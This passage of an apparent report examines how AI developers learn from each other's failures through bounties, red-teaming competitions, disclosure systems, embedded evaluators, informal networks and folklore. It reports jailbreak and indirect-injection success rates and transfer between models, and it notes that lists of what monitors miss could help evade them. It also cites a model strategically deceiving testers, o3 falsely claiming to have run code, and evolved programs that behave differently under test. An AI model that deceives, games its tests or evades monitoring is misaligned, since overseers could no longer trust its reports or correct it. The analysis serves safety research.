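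Some companies pay for jailbreaks through bug bounties. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its safeguards on biology, and had participants sign an agreement to keep their prompts and findings confidential. This secrecy keeps dangerous prompts off the internet, but it also prevents other companies from learning about the winning attack.

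### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

A competition with several sponsors can inform many developers at once. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, sponsored by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they faced. The models worked as agents in 44 invented jobs with simulated tools. In one, the model was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and attackers tried to make it reveal another patient's file. An automated judge scored each attack, and government experts heard appeals.

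Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make the models break their rules, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per user session, which could include several attempts, was 12.7%. Indirect injections succeeded far more often (27.1%) than direct ones (5.7%). Claude models were the most resistant, but every model broke its rules repeatedly.

Zou and colleagues then tested whether attacks that had worked on one model would work on the others. Attacks that worked on a resistant model usually worked on less resistant ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with a different harmful request inserted each time, worked on 58% of the tasks for one of Google's models and on 33% for models from Meta and Cohere.

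The organizers also ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most models failed at nearly every task within 10 to 100 tries. These rates are higher than a new attacker could expect, because the organizers had selected attacks that already worked. Developers have since replaced most of these models. But the failures of the two models from outside the competition are good evidence that different developers' models shared weaknesses without the developers knowing it. A developer with a weaker model could learn a lot by testing it with attacks that had beaten a stronger rival. Waiting for a more capable model would have been a poor substitute for this testing, since capability had little consistent relation to resistance.

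### Why attackers learn little about training

An attacker sees a model's inputs and outputs, which is enough to prove a jailbreak because the harmful answer is the proof. Competitions and bounties also define in advance which answers count and reward them quickly, so skilled people concentrate on getting those answers.

The scoring bug offers no such target, because it produces no forbidden answer that a contestant could submit.

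Outsiders sometimes find the symptoms of an alignment failure but cannot confirm the cause. In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run computer code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, the model claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested several causes, including training that rewarded correct answers however the model reached them, but could not check any of them without OpenAI's training records. Another developer could immediately test its own model for the same false claims, but would have to work out the cause from its own records.

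### How software companies hear about a shared flaw

Software security has established ways of telling several companies about the same flaw. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software and gives it time to release a fix before she publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which often handles flaws that affect many companies, normally allows 45. Because the deadline is fixed, a company can't keep a flaw secret forever by ignoring the report.

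Publicly known flaws also get an identifying number under a system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the nonprofit MITRE started in 1999. The number lets people confirm that they are talking about the same flaw. A hospital can ask each of its suppliers whether a given CVE affects their products, and a scanning program can look for that flaw.

In 2008 this approach helped fix a flaw in the internet's address system that was present in many companies' software. Dan Kaminsky, who found the flaw, told the companies privately. Their engineers met at Microsoft in March and released patches together on July 8. Kaminsky wanted to withhold the details for another month so network operators could install the patches, but the details leaked after 13 days.

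When Shayne Longpre and colleagues wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), AI models had no system for reporting flaws comparable to the one for software, so researchers who found flaws had to improvise. In 2023, for example, Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, because that was the custom in software. Less well-connected researchers may not know whom to tell, or may keep quiet because a company's terms of service forbid the testing that revealed the flaw.

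Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies. The first is a standard report form that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the flaw, together with rules of conduct for testers. The second is for developers to accept reports of all kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and to promise not to sue or ban testers who follow the rules. The third is a shared center that passes each report to every developer it may affect. Irregular did something similar for its own customers in July 2026, but a center could also warn developers that had never hired the same supplier.

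Methods for tracking software flaws only partly suit AI. The CVE system already includes some flaws in AI products, such as one from 2025 in which a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. But a jailbreak may work only some of the time, a fix may only make it work less often, and developers can't always tell when a fix is complete. A company may also change a model without renaming it.

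The numbering could still be useful for faults in training. If the scoring bug had a number, a regulator or customer could ask every developer whether it had checked for that bug, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Someone inside a company would have to report the bug first, because no outside tester could find it.

### Whether publishing a flaw arms attackers

The usual objection to publishing flaws is that criminals read the reports too. This is a serious concern for AI because repairs can be slow. A company may need to retrain a model to remove a weakness, and a developer that has released a model's weights can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. If an attack transfers between models, criminals can also use a report about one company's product to attack other companies' products.

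Supporters of disclosure reply that attackers find and trade flaws anyway, as the jailbreak communities do, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant. Publication also pressures companies to fix flaws. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found in a 2010 study that software companies were about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time once a flaw was public.

The reply is persuasive for a flaw that companies can repair within a few months, but much less so for a prompt that gets a freely downloadable model to help make a biological weapon. In that case a private warning to other developers is safer than publication. Other options fall between the two. Zou and colleagues, for example, planned to publish test cases but keep their leaderboard private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep developers from training their models to resist only the known attacks.

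Publishing most training failures would do little to help attackers. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that a scoring program could read a model's reasoning, for example. The main exception is a list of the behaviors that a company's monitor misses, which an attacker, or a misaligned model that had read the list, could use to avoid detection. Companies could share such a list privately and publish the rest.

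### What outside evaluators see

Evaluators can learn more about the causes of failures than attackers can because companies give them access. At first this access was mostly early use of a model. In 2024 the British and American government institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) explains the methods in detail and includes the instructions for an automated grader, so other testers could reuse them.

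An outside evaluator that tests several companies' models can notice problems that one company's tests would miss. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, because it strategically deceived people more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Anthropic separately discovered that it had accidentally left out training data meant to stop the model from obeying harmful instructions, which an outside evaluator could not have found. It reported that later versions largely fixed the problem.

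Since 2025, evaluators have also seen internal documents and talked to staff. In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company and needed that company's approval to disclose confidential information. A company could also withdraw without a public announcement.

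An evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions even when it relies on confidential material. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. Other companies that survey their staff to judge what their models can do could avoid these mistakes by reading METR's review.

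Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught failures like the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR such access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require some redactions. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything publicly because some information would help malicious people or is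 commercially sensitive.

A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as pilots. The table compares them with the arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risk assessments and the evidence behind them | Anthropic can require redactions |
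| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say in conversation, or Apollo must establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
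| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Outside evaluators have narrower access at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to provide employee-level access.

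Some of the work could uncover faults like the scoring bug. METR will be able to sample OpenAI's largest RL run, including records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. Those records may not show what the scoring programs received, so METR would need to ask for that too. Mowshowitz quotes a plan that lets METR set its own priorities within the agreed access, which should make it easier to follow up on anything odd.

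Redactions may remove the parts of a report that other developers most need. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable for a report on research speed. But details that help a rival fix its training often also help it train better models, so the same rule could remove much of a useful account of a training failure.

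METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. All the evaluators can also explain when restrictions weaken their reports. These disclosures help the public judge how far to trust a conclusion, but engineers elsewhere can't run a test they haven't seen. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish evidence as well as verdicts because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Without the evidence, other researchers can't find mistakes in the methods or improve them.

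Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That makes it harder for OpenAI's managers to ignore a fault, but other companies do not learn about the fault this way.

### The auditors due by December 31

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House's AI task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January deadlines for internal control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord behind these deadlines is not binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

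The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to check against exist. An auditor usually compares what a company does with what it has promised or what a rule requires. If no rule mentions keeping reasoning away from scoring programs, an auditor could approve a company with the bug. If the January standards include such a rule, the audits could make six companies check for the bug within a few months, even if their auditors share nothing about their clients.

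The auditors' independence will also matter, because a firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be discreet about what it finds. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic already pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce avoids part of this conflict because OpenAI covers its computing and other practical costs but pays it nothing beyond that.

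### What an evaluator can take to the next client

METR is in an unusually good position to spread lessons between AI developers. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it now has agreements to examine confidential material at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who found a scoring leak at one could in principle warn the other the same day.

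Her confidentiality obligations would normally prevent this. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organization. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, which they refer to by codenames (METR, 2026). METR researchers working with OpenAI might therefore never hear what their colleagues had found at Anthropic. Companies would probably not provide such access without these rules. Attackers also have reason to target an organization that holds several companies' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that somebody had stolen a key to its accounts for public AI models that March, and that others had probed its systems in May. It believes that they obtained no sensitive information.

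Evaluators can more easily carry their methods between organizations. In 2024, Apollo ran the same tests on six leading models to check for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. METR has released Hawk, its software for running tests on a large scale, and at least one government unit was using it or due to start, according to METR's June 2026 progress report. Sharing a test can spread knowledge of a symptom without revealing which company's model first showed it.

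No public account describes an evaluator changing its tests at one company because of something it found at another. METR's work on monitoring comes close. METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. The second team probably learned something from the first, but nobody has published an example of a specific test that they shared.

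METR also searched its own evaluations for agents that had broken into outside systems, and had found no evidence of any by the end of August 2026. The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic probably prompted the search, which came soon after they became public. But METR could have learned of them from the news rather than through its confidential work.

An evaluator could share more of what it learns without breaking confidentiality by asking every client the same questions. Anthropic first noticed confusion about its treatment of reasoning in 2025 because METR asked about it. If METR asks every client whether its scoring programs can read the model's reasoning, asking OpenAI would reveal nothing about Anthropic. But with so few clients, a new question could reveal which one had the problem the evaluator just found. METR could reduce that risk by starting with a long list of questions, including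 some about faults nobody has found yet, and by adding new questions for all its clients on a fixed date.

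## Informal networks, forums and stories

An engineer who suspects a fault in her company's training code can also call a friend at a rival company and ask whether he has seen it. She may have an answer that evening, without any agreement between the companies. In the American steel industry, firms that shared information this way usually got something in return, though managers might fear that their staff are giving away secrets for nothing.

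### How steelmakers traded know-how

In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988, first published as an article in 1987), Eric von Hippel studied minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. From about 40 American minimill companies, he chose the four largest and six randomly selected others, then interviewed plant managers and others who knew the process, mostly by telephone. He asked whether they had developed know-how that competitors would want, whether they traded it, with whom, and what they held back. He also asked each firm to name any company that behaved differently, which led him to add an eleventh, Quanex.

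All ten of the original firms traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Typically, an engineer with a problem called somebody he had met at a conference. The person he called refused if the answer was vital to his own firm, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed able to return the favor one day. Some firms trained a rival's workers free of charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept accounts, but people who had received help felt strongly obliged to repay it. An interviewee at Bayou Steel said the amount the firm exchanged depended on what the other side knew. Quanex refused to trade because it believed it had nothing to learn from minimills. It regarded makers of specialty steel as its real competitors, and those firms normally kept their secrets.

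Engineers sometimes misjudged what a secret was worth. One firm could roll a shape that no other minimill could, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, about half the full cost of making a ton of ordinary wire rod. It kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining it to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

Von Hippel relied on managers' accounts of their own trading and could not check them. He offered the study as proof that such trading exists, and his pilot interviews suggested that it varies by industry. Aerospace engineers traded widely, for example, but makers of powdered metals rarely or never did.

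### When sharing pays

Von Hippel also built a simple model of when rivals benefit from trading know-how. Suppose two rivals each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth R to a company if its rival also has it, and R + ΔR if its rival does not. If both companies keep their secrets, each gets R + ΔR. If they trade, each has two pieces that its rival also has, worth 2R in total. Trading is therefore better whenever R is greater than ΔR.

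The table uses invented numbers to apply this to two kinds of AI know-how. The safety fix is a test that detects whether a model's reasoning reaches the scoring program. It saves its owner a bad training run whether or not a rival has it, and customers would hardly notice the difference. The capability trick is a cheaper way to train a coding model, and it wins customers only while rivals lack it.

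| Value to each company | Safety fix | Capability trick |
|---|---|---|
| When both have it (R) | 10 | 10 |
| Extra while the rival lacks it (ΔR) | 2 | 30 |
| Both trade (2R) | 20 | 20 |
| Both keep their secrets (R + ΔR) | 12 | 40 |

Two companies with different safety fixes gain 8 each by trading them, but two companies with different capability tricks lose 20 each.

A company could also accept its rival's safety fix and give nothing in return. Its payoff would then be 22, compared with 20 from an honest trade, and its rival would get only 10. But if the rival refused to trade again, the company would get 12 instead of 20 each time they could have traded. Trading honestly is at least as good as cheating if each exchange has at least a 20% chance of leading to another. Engineers who expect to meet at conferences for years can therefore trust each other without a contract.

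Both values can change over time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they traded know-how freely, stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract, and resumed after the award. By the same logic, AI engineers would be most guarded in the weeks before a major release, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Keeping a safety fix secret can be worth more than this. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post by a participant in an AI safety training program, points out that safer models are often more useful, so a company may want to keep a reliable cure for reward hacking to itself. If ΔR for such a cure were 12, keeping it would be worth 22 and trading it 20. The post also describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry and found that companies guarded safety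 knowledge as a competitive advantage. Buyers and regulators already want evidence that a driverless car is safe. If they come to demand such evidence for AI models, safety fixes would become more valuable, and engineers might have to be more secretive about them.

### Where AI researchers meet

Much of the public discussion of alignment takes place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a linked site where only approved members can post. Researchers share work on both sites that they might never turn into a formal paper, including failures. In March 2025, for example, a Google DeepMind team reported there that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team decided to put less work into them, and its report could save a researcher elsewhere months.

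Many of the same people also meet in person, especially around San Francisco. The nonprofit that runs LessWrong also runs Lighthaven, a group of buildings in Berkeley where people worried about AI regularly meet technology figures, according to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025). Constellation, a Berkeley research center, holds weekly seminars and says some papers exist only because their authors met there. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, says conversations at Constellation helped form his views on which AI threats matter most. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a press report that researchers from rival companies have lived together in San Francisco group houses, where they discussed papers that might hold clues to the next breakthrough.

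Training programs bring newcomers into these circles. One of the largest, MATS, has fellows spend about three months on research under an experienced mentor. By early 2026, it had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, some of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS now runs three fellowships a year and pays for housing and meals, so fellows with mentors at competing companies can end up living together.

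In a MATS survey of 72 former fellows, 63% had met a research collaborator through the program. One described learning about the field by "osmosis" from seminars, other fellows and people at parties. Another said they now had friends at various organizations who passed on information. Fewer than half of those invited responded, and people with good experiences may have been more likely to do so. The survey shows that the program creates contacts between organizations, but it did not measure whether those contacts pass on lessons about failures.

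### What people say in private

In Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, a well-connected researcher outside the AI companies says that contacts from AI safety usually share only what their employers would approve of. Other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be leaks of important proprietary information.

The people most interested in failures are the most discreet, which is nearly the reverse of what von Hippel's model predicts. One explanation is that the model describes the interests of companies, but individuals do the talking. Von Hippel recognized this problem. An engineer may help a rival partly to impress a future employer, but she has to be careful because employers don't want to hire someone who betrays secrets. Managers in the minimills knew about the trading and approved of it, while engineers in some other industries traded more secretively.

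People probably also have more personal reasons to share good news than bad. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants expected news of AI capabilities to spread partly through insiders leaking milestones and a culture of boasting. An engineer may enjoy hinting at a party that her company's new model is astonishing, but she has less reason to mention that it learned to hide its reasoning because of a mistake in her code.

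When news of a failure does spread, it may be too vague to use. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*, an anonymous researcher mentions rumors of unsuccessful, unpublished experiments in scalable oversight. Someone who heard these rumors might become more cautious about this research, but could not tell which method had failed or whether the idea was bad or the implementation had a bug.

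None of these accounts describes a company fixing a particular training fault because of a private conversation. Such conversations leave few records, so this is weak evidence about how often they happen. But the AI networks differ from the steelmakers' in who takes part, which matters for spreading knowledge of bugs. The minimill engineers who talked to each other ran the furnaces themselves, whereas the AI safety community consists largely of researchers, and the person who maintains the scoring code may be an engineer who has never been to Lighthaven.

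### Findings that stay inside companies

Employers limit what researchers can discuss freely. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, as companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI turned to commercial products around 2022, they began restricting what staff could publish and post online.

*On closed-door AI safety research* states with confidence, based on accounts from several current and former employees, that leading companies keep some safety research internal. It is much less certain about why, and suggests that ordinary reasons might be enough to explain it. Writing a good paper takes time, and small engineering improvements, such as a check on what the scoring program receives, may not seem worth publishing.

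People who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of how much of its safety work it published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it went unpublished. Leo Gao said that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing safety work that dealt mainly with practical problems such as abuse and prompt injection. But Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao acknowledged that his own experience might be unusual.

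A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Waiting for a solution would delay warnings when they are most useful, since another company may be training a model with the same fault while the first looks for a fix. Two Anthropic researchers described a more permissive approach, in which staff were generally free to publish but weighed the benefit against the effort.

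The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If researchers lack time, companies could let them post short, rough notes, as the author suggests. If executives are protecting an advantage, making it easier to publish will change little. Some findings get out in either case. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

### Who is left out

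Informal networks work best for companies that have something to offer. Von Hippel found that minimills traded valuable know-how only with firms that could offer some in return. In the earlier example, a company that gives its safety fix to a newcomer with nothing to trade drops from 12 to 10, while the newcomer gains 10. New AI companies therefore have trouble learning through private conversations unless their founders have friends from previous jobs.

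There is an exception when a rival's accident would hurt the whole industry. Von Hippel suggested that chemical companies might gain by sharing information about the hazards of dioxin, a toxic by-product. In his model, ΔR is then negative, because a company is worse off when its rivals do not know. If ΔR were −2, telling the newcomer would raise the first company's value from 8 to 10. A company that sees a fault this way should warn everyone, including firms that can never offer useful information in return.

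*On closed-door AI safety research* expresses doubt that informal diffusion would reach Chinese laboratories, which face barriers of distance, language and politics. Their staff can read public forum posts but are unlikely to hear the private conversations that follow in Berkeley. Von Hippel anticipated this kind of division when he suggested that American or Japanese chipmakers might trade know-how only with companies from their own country.

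Companies that use AI models without training them are also largely outside these networks. A hospital or bank has little use for advice on reinforcement learning, but it needs to know how models fail in practice. It may see failures that the developer's tests missed, so leaving it out also deprives developers of information.

### Anecdotes of evolution outwitting its designers

Stories spread beyond people who know each other, and some have been computing folklore for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use simulated evolution, in which a computer makes many slightly altered copies of a program and often keeps those that score best on a fitness function. Like the reward in reinforcement learning, this function may measure something other than what the researcher wanted.

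Researchers had mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth, which Lehman and colleagues called "prone to error and outright loss". A program that exploited a bug seemed like a nuisance, so its designer fixed the bug and published the intended experiment. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They recruited the contributors of the selected stories as co-authors, so most accounts were first-hand.

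In one story, a program for repairing software had to produce output that matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. Anyone who trains a coding model could still take this as a warning to check whether the model can alter its own tests.

Charles Ofria's story resembles a worry about current AI models, which may behave differently when they recognize a test. He wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. This worked at first, but then copying speeds began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

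Ofria made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so many went undetected in the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally solved this by tracking speeds in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. This account includes the symptom, the cause, a fix that failed and a fix that worked, which is more than many incident reports contain. But the stories in the collection were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

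In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, combined several such collections in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended result. The list began with about 30 examples, and readers soon added 20 more through a form. Krakovna estimated she had spent about ten hours on it by then. Forum posts still linked to the list in July 2026.

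Krakovna found that people who hear one example often reply that the designer should simply close the loophole. Fifty examples make that answer much less convincing, because each loophole was obvious only in hindsight. The list also gave people examples they could trace to a source. However, its short summaries omit much of the detail in accounts like Ofria's, so an engineer who wants to fix a similar fault has to follow the links.

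### The tank story

The best-known story of this kind is probably false. In a common version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on photographs of forests with and without tanks, and it correctly classified photographs they had held back. But in the Army's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all come from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

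The writer Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* but found no original source, although he and others had looked for more than five years. The versions differ on whose tanks they were, whether the network had detected clouds, shadows or how the film was developed instead of tanks, and how anyone discovered the mistake. In 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the story a legend in one publication but not in another.

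Branwen traces the story to a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that a network trained to find tanks had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Branwen thinks the speakers were probably Laveen Kanal and a colleague, whose method seems to have removed differences in overall brightness. The Army then classified their results, so they could not publish a reply, and people who retold the story presented Fredkin's suggestion as fact. Parts of this reconstruction are guesswork, but it fits the evidence better than the legend.

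A more recent example shows how quickly a story can change. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people would notice the flaw. By 2017 a writer was describing the flaw as an accident. The story of Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable training environments could easily be distorted in the same way, if people remember that a model attacked other systems but forget that its developers had built it to study that risk.

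People who retell a story tend to remember the kind of failure, because it is the punchline, and forget the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each teller keeps the punchline 98% of the time but the fix only 80% of the time. After ten retellings, 82% of versions would still have the punchline, but only 11% would have the fix. Retellers can also change the cause. In some versions of the tank story, the network fails on photographs held back from the original set, which suggests that it memorized its examples and needed more of them. In others, it fails only on photographs from elsewhere, so more pictures from the same cloudy and sunny days would not help. The researchers would need pictures of tanks in every kind of weather.

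A made-up story can still teach a valid lesson if the failure it describes is possible. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, encountered a real case when his students photographed 54 kinds of insects in alcohol, one kind at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and the classifier learned to rely on the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich discovered this with a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's answer. He concluded that researchers should always randomize the order in which they take photographs like these.

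Dietterich already knew the tank story, and was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book". Knowing about this kind of failure had not led him to shuffle the insects. One case does not prove that the story is useless, since people who avoid a mistake because of a story rarely have an anecdote to tell. Branwen nevertheless thinks people should stop telling the tank story, because he believes it gives no idea of how common the problem is and encourages people to expect AI failures to be obvious and amusing. Dietterich's story is better to pass on, because it is true and includes a way to detect the fault and a way to prevent it.

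## What studies of other industries measured

Dietterich had heard the tank story and made the same mistake anyway, but one researcher's experience can't show how often warnings fail. Management researchers have studied industries with long records of failure, including rocketry, aviation, banking and coal mining. They ask whether organizations fail less often after they have failed themselves, and whether they fail less often after other organizations have failed. There is more evidence on the first question, but AI developers that hope to learn from each other need evidence on the second.

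### The learning curve

Most of these studies adapt the learning curve, an old finding that factories make things more cheaply as they make more of them. To study safety, researchers replace the cost with a failure rate. A simple version of the model is:

log F(t) = a − b log K(t−1) − c log J(t−1)

Here F(t) is an organization's failure rate in month t, K is its own accumulated experience, J is the accumulated experience of other organizations, and a sets the starting level. The number b measures how much the organization learns from its own experience, and c measures how much it learns from everyone else's. The others' experience would make no difference if c were zero, while doubling it would cut the failure rate by about 19% if c were 0.3.

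Experience can also fade, so researchers often use a stock of knowledge that shrinks over time:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

The new experience q(t) might be the number of ships a yard built that month or the number of rockets a launch organization lost. λ (lambda) is the share of last month's stock of experience that survives, so a λ of 1 means the organization forgets nothing.

### Rockets

Orbital launches suit this kind of study because failures are hard to hide. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) looked separately at launch organizations' experience of failure and of success. It used more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, but they seemed to learn little from past successes.

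University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes two space shuttle flights that Desai used to illustrate the difference. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, so NASA did little to investigate. Three months later, foam damaged Columbia's wing at launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

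These results are about organizations' own failures. A rival could see that a rocket had failed without learning why. Reports on launch failures often circulated in only about a dozen copies, according to The Space Review's *Actually, we need more successful failures*. Some lessons took decades to spread, if they spread at all. In the late 1950s, the manager of America's Jupiter missile program dismissed a question about propellant sloshing in the tanks, and sloshing then sent the next missile tumbling out of control. The article compares this with the second flight of SpaceX's Falcon 1, which also failed because of sloshing, about fifty years later.

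In *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) put the industry's overall failure rate above 5% per launch and found no significant improvement in fifty years. This is compatible with Madsen and Desai's result if experienced organizations improve while new companies and rockets keep arriving with high failure rates. But if newcomers inherited most of what others had learned, the overall rate should have fallen.

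### Airlines

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 1,346 accidents and serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They read the official report on each event and sorted its causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error. They calculated how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight. Their index of this variety is zero if every cause falls into one category and 1.39 if the causes divide equally among four.

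Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, where the average was about 4. Repeated accidents of the same kind helped an airline prevent more of that kind only when each accident had a single cause.

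An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety might help. A pilot at his airline took off without removing ice from the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on another plane's engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Either accident alone could have been blamed on the pilot or the mechanics. Together they led the airline to notice that its emphasis on leaving on time had made everyone rush.

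Variety helped mainly airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the industry gained experience, but they may not have been learning from other airlines. Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience as the total miles all airlines had flown, not as other airlines' accidents. Total miles rise every year, and over the same years aircraft improved and regulations changed. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledged that these changes could explain the improvement. They also suggested that airlines with mixed fleets, which tended to be larger, had better access to industry data and more often had departments to analyze it.

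Organizations with good access to each other's lessons do not always act on them. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways, which flew the same unusual aircraft, had recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. The changes might not have prevented the crash.

### Banks and coal mines

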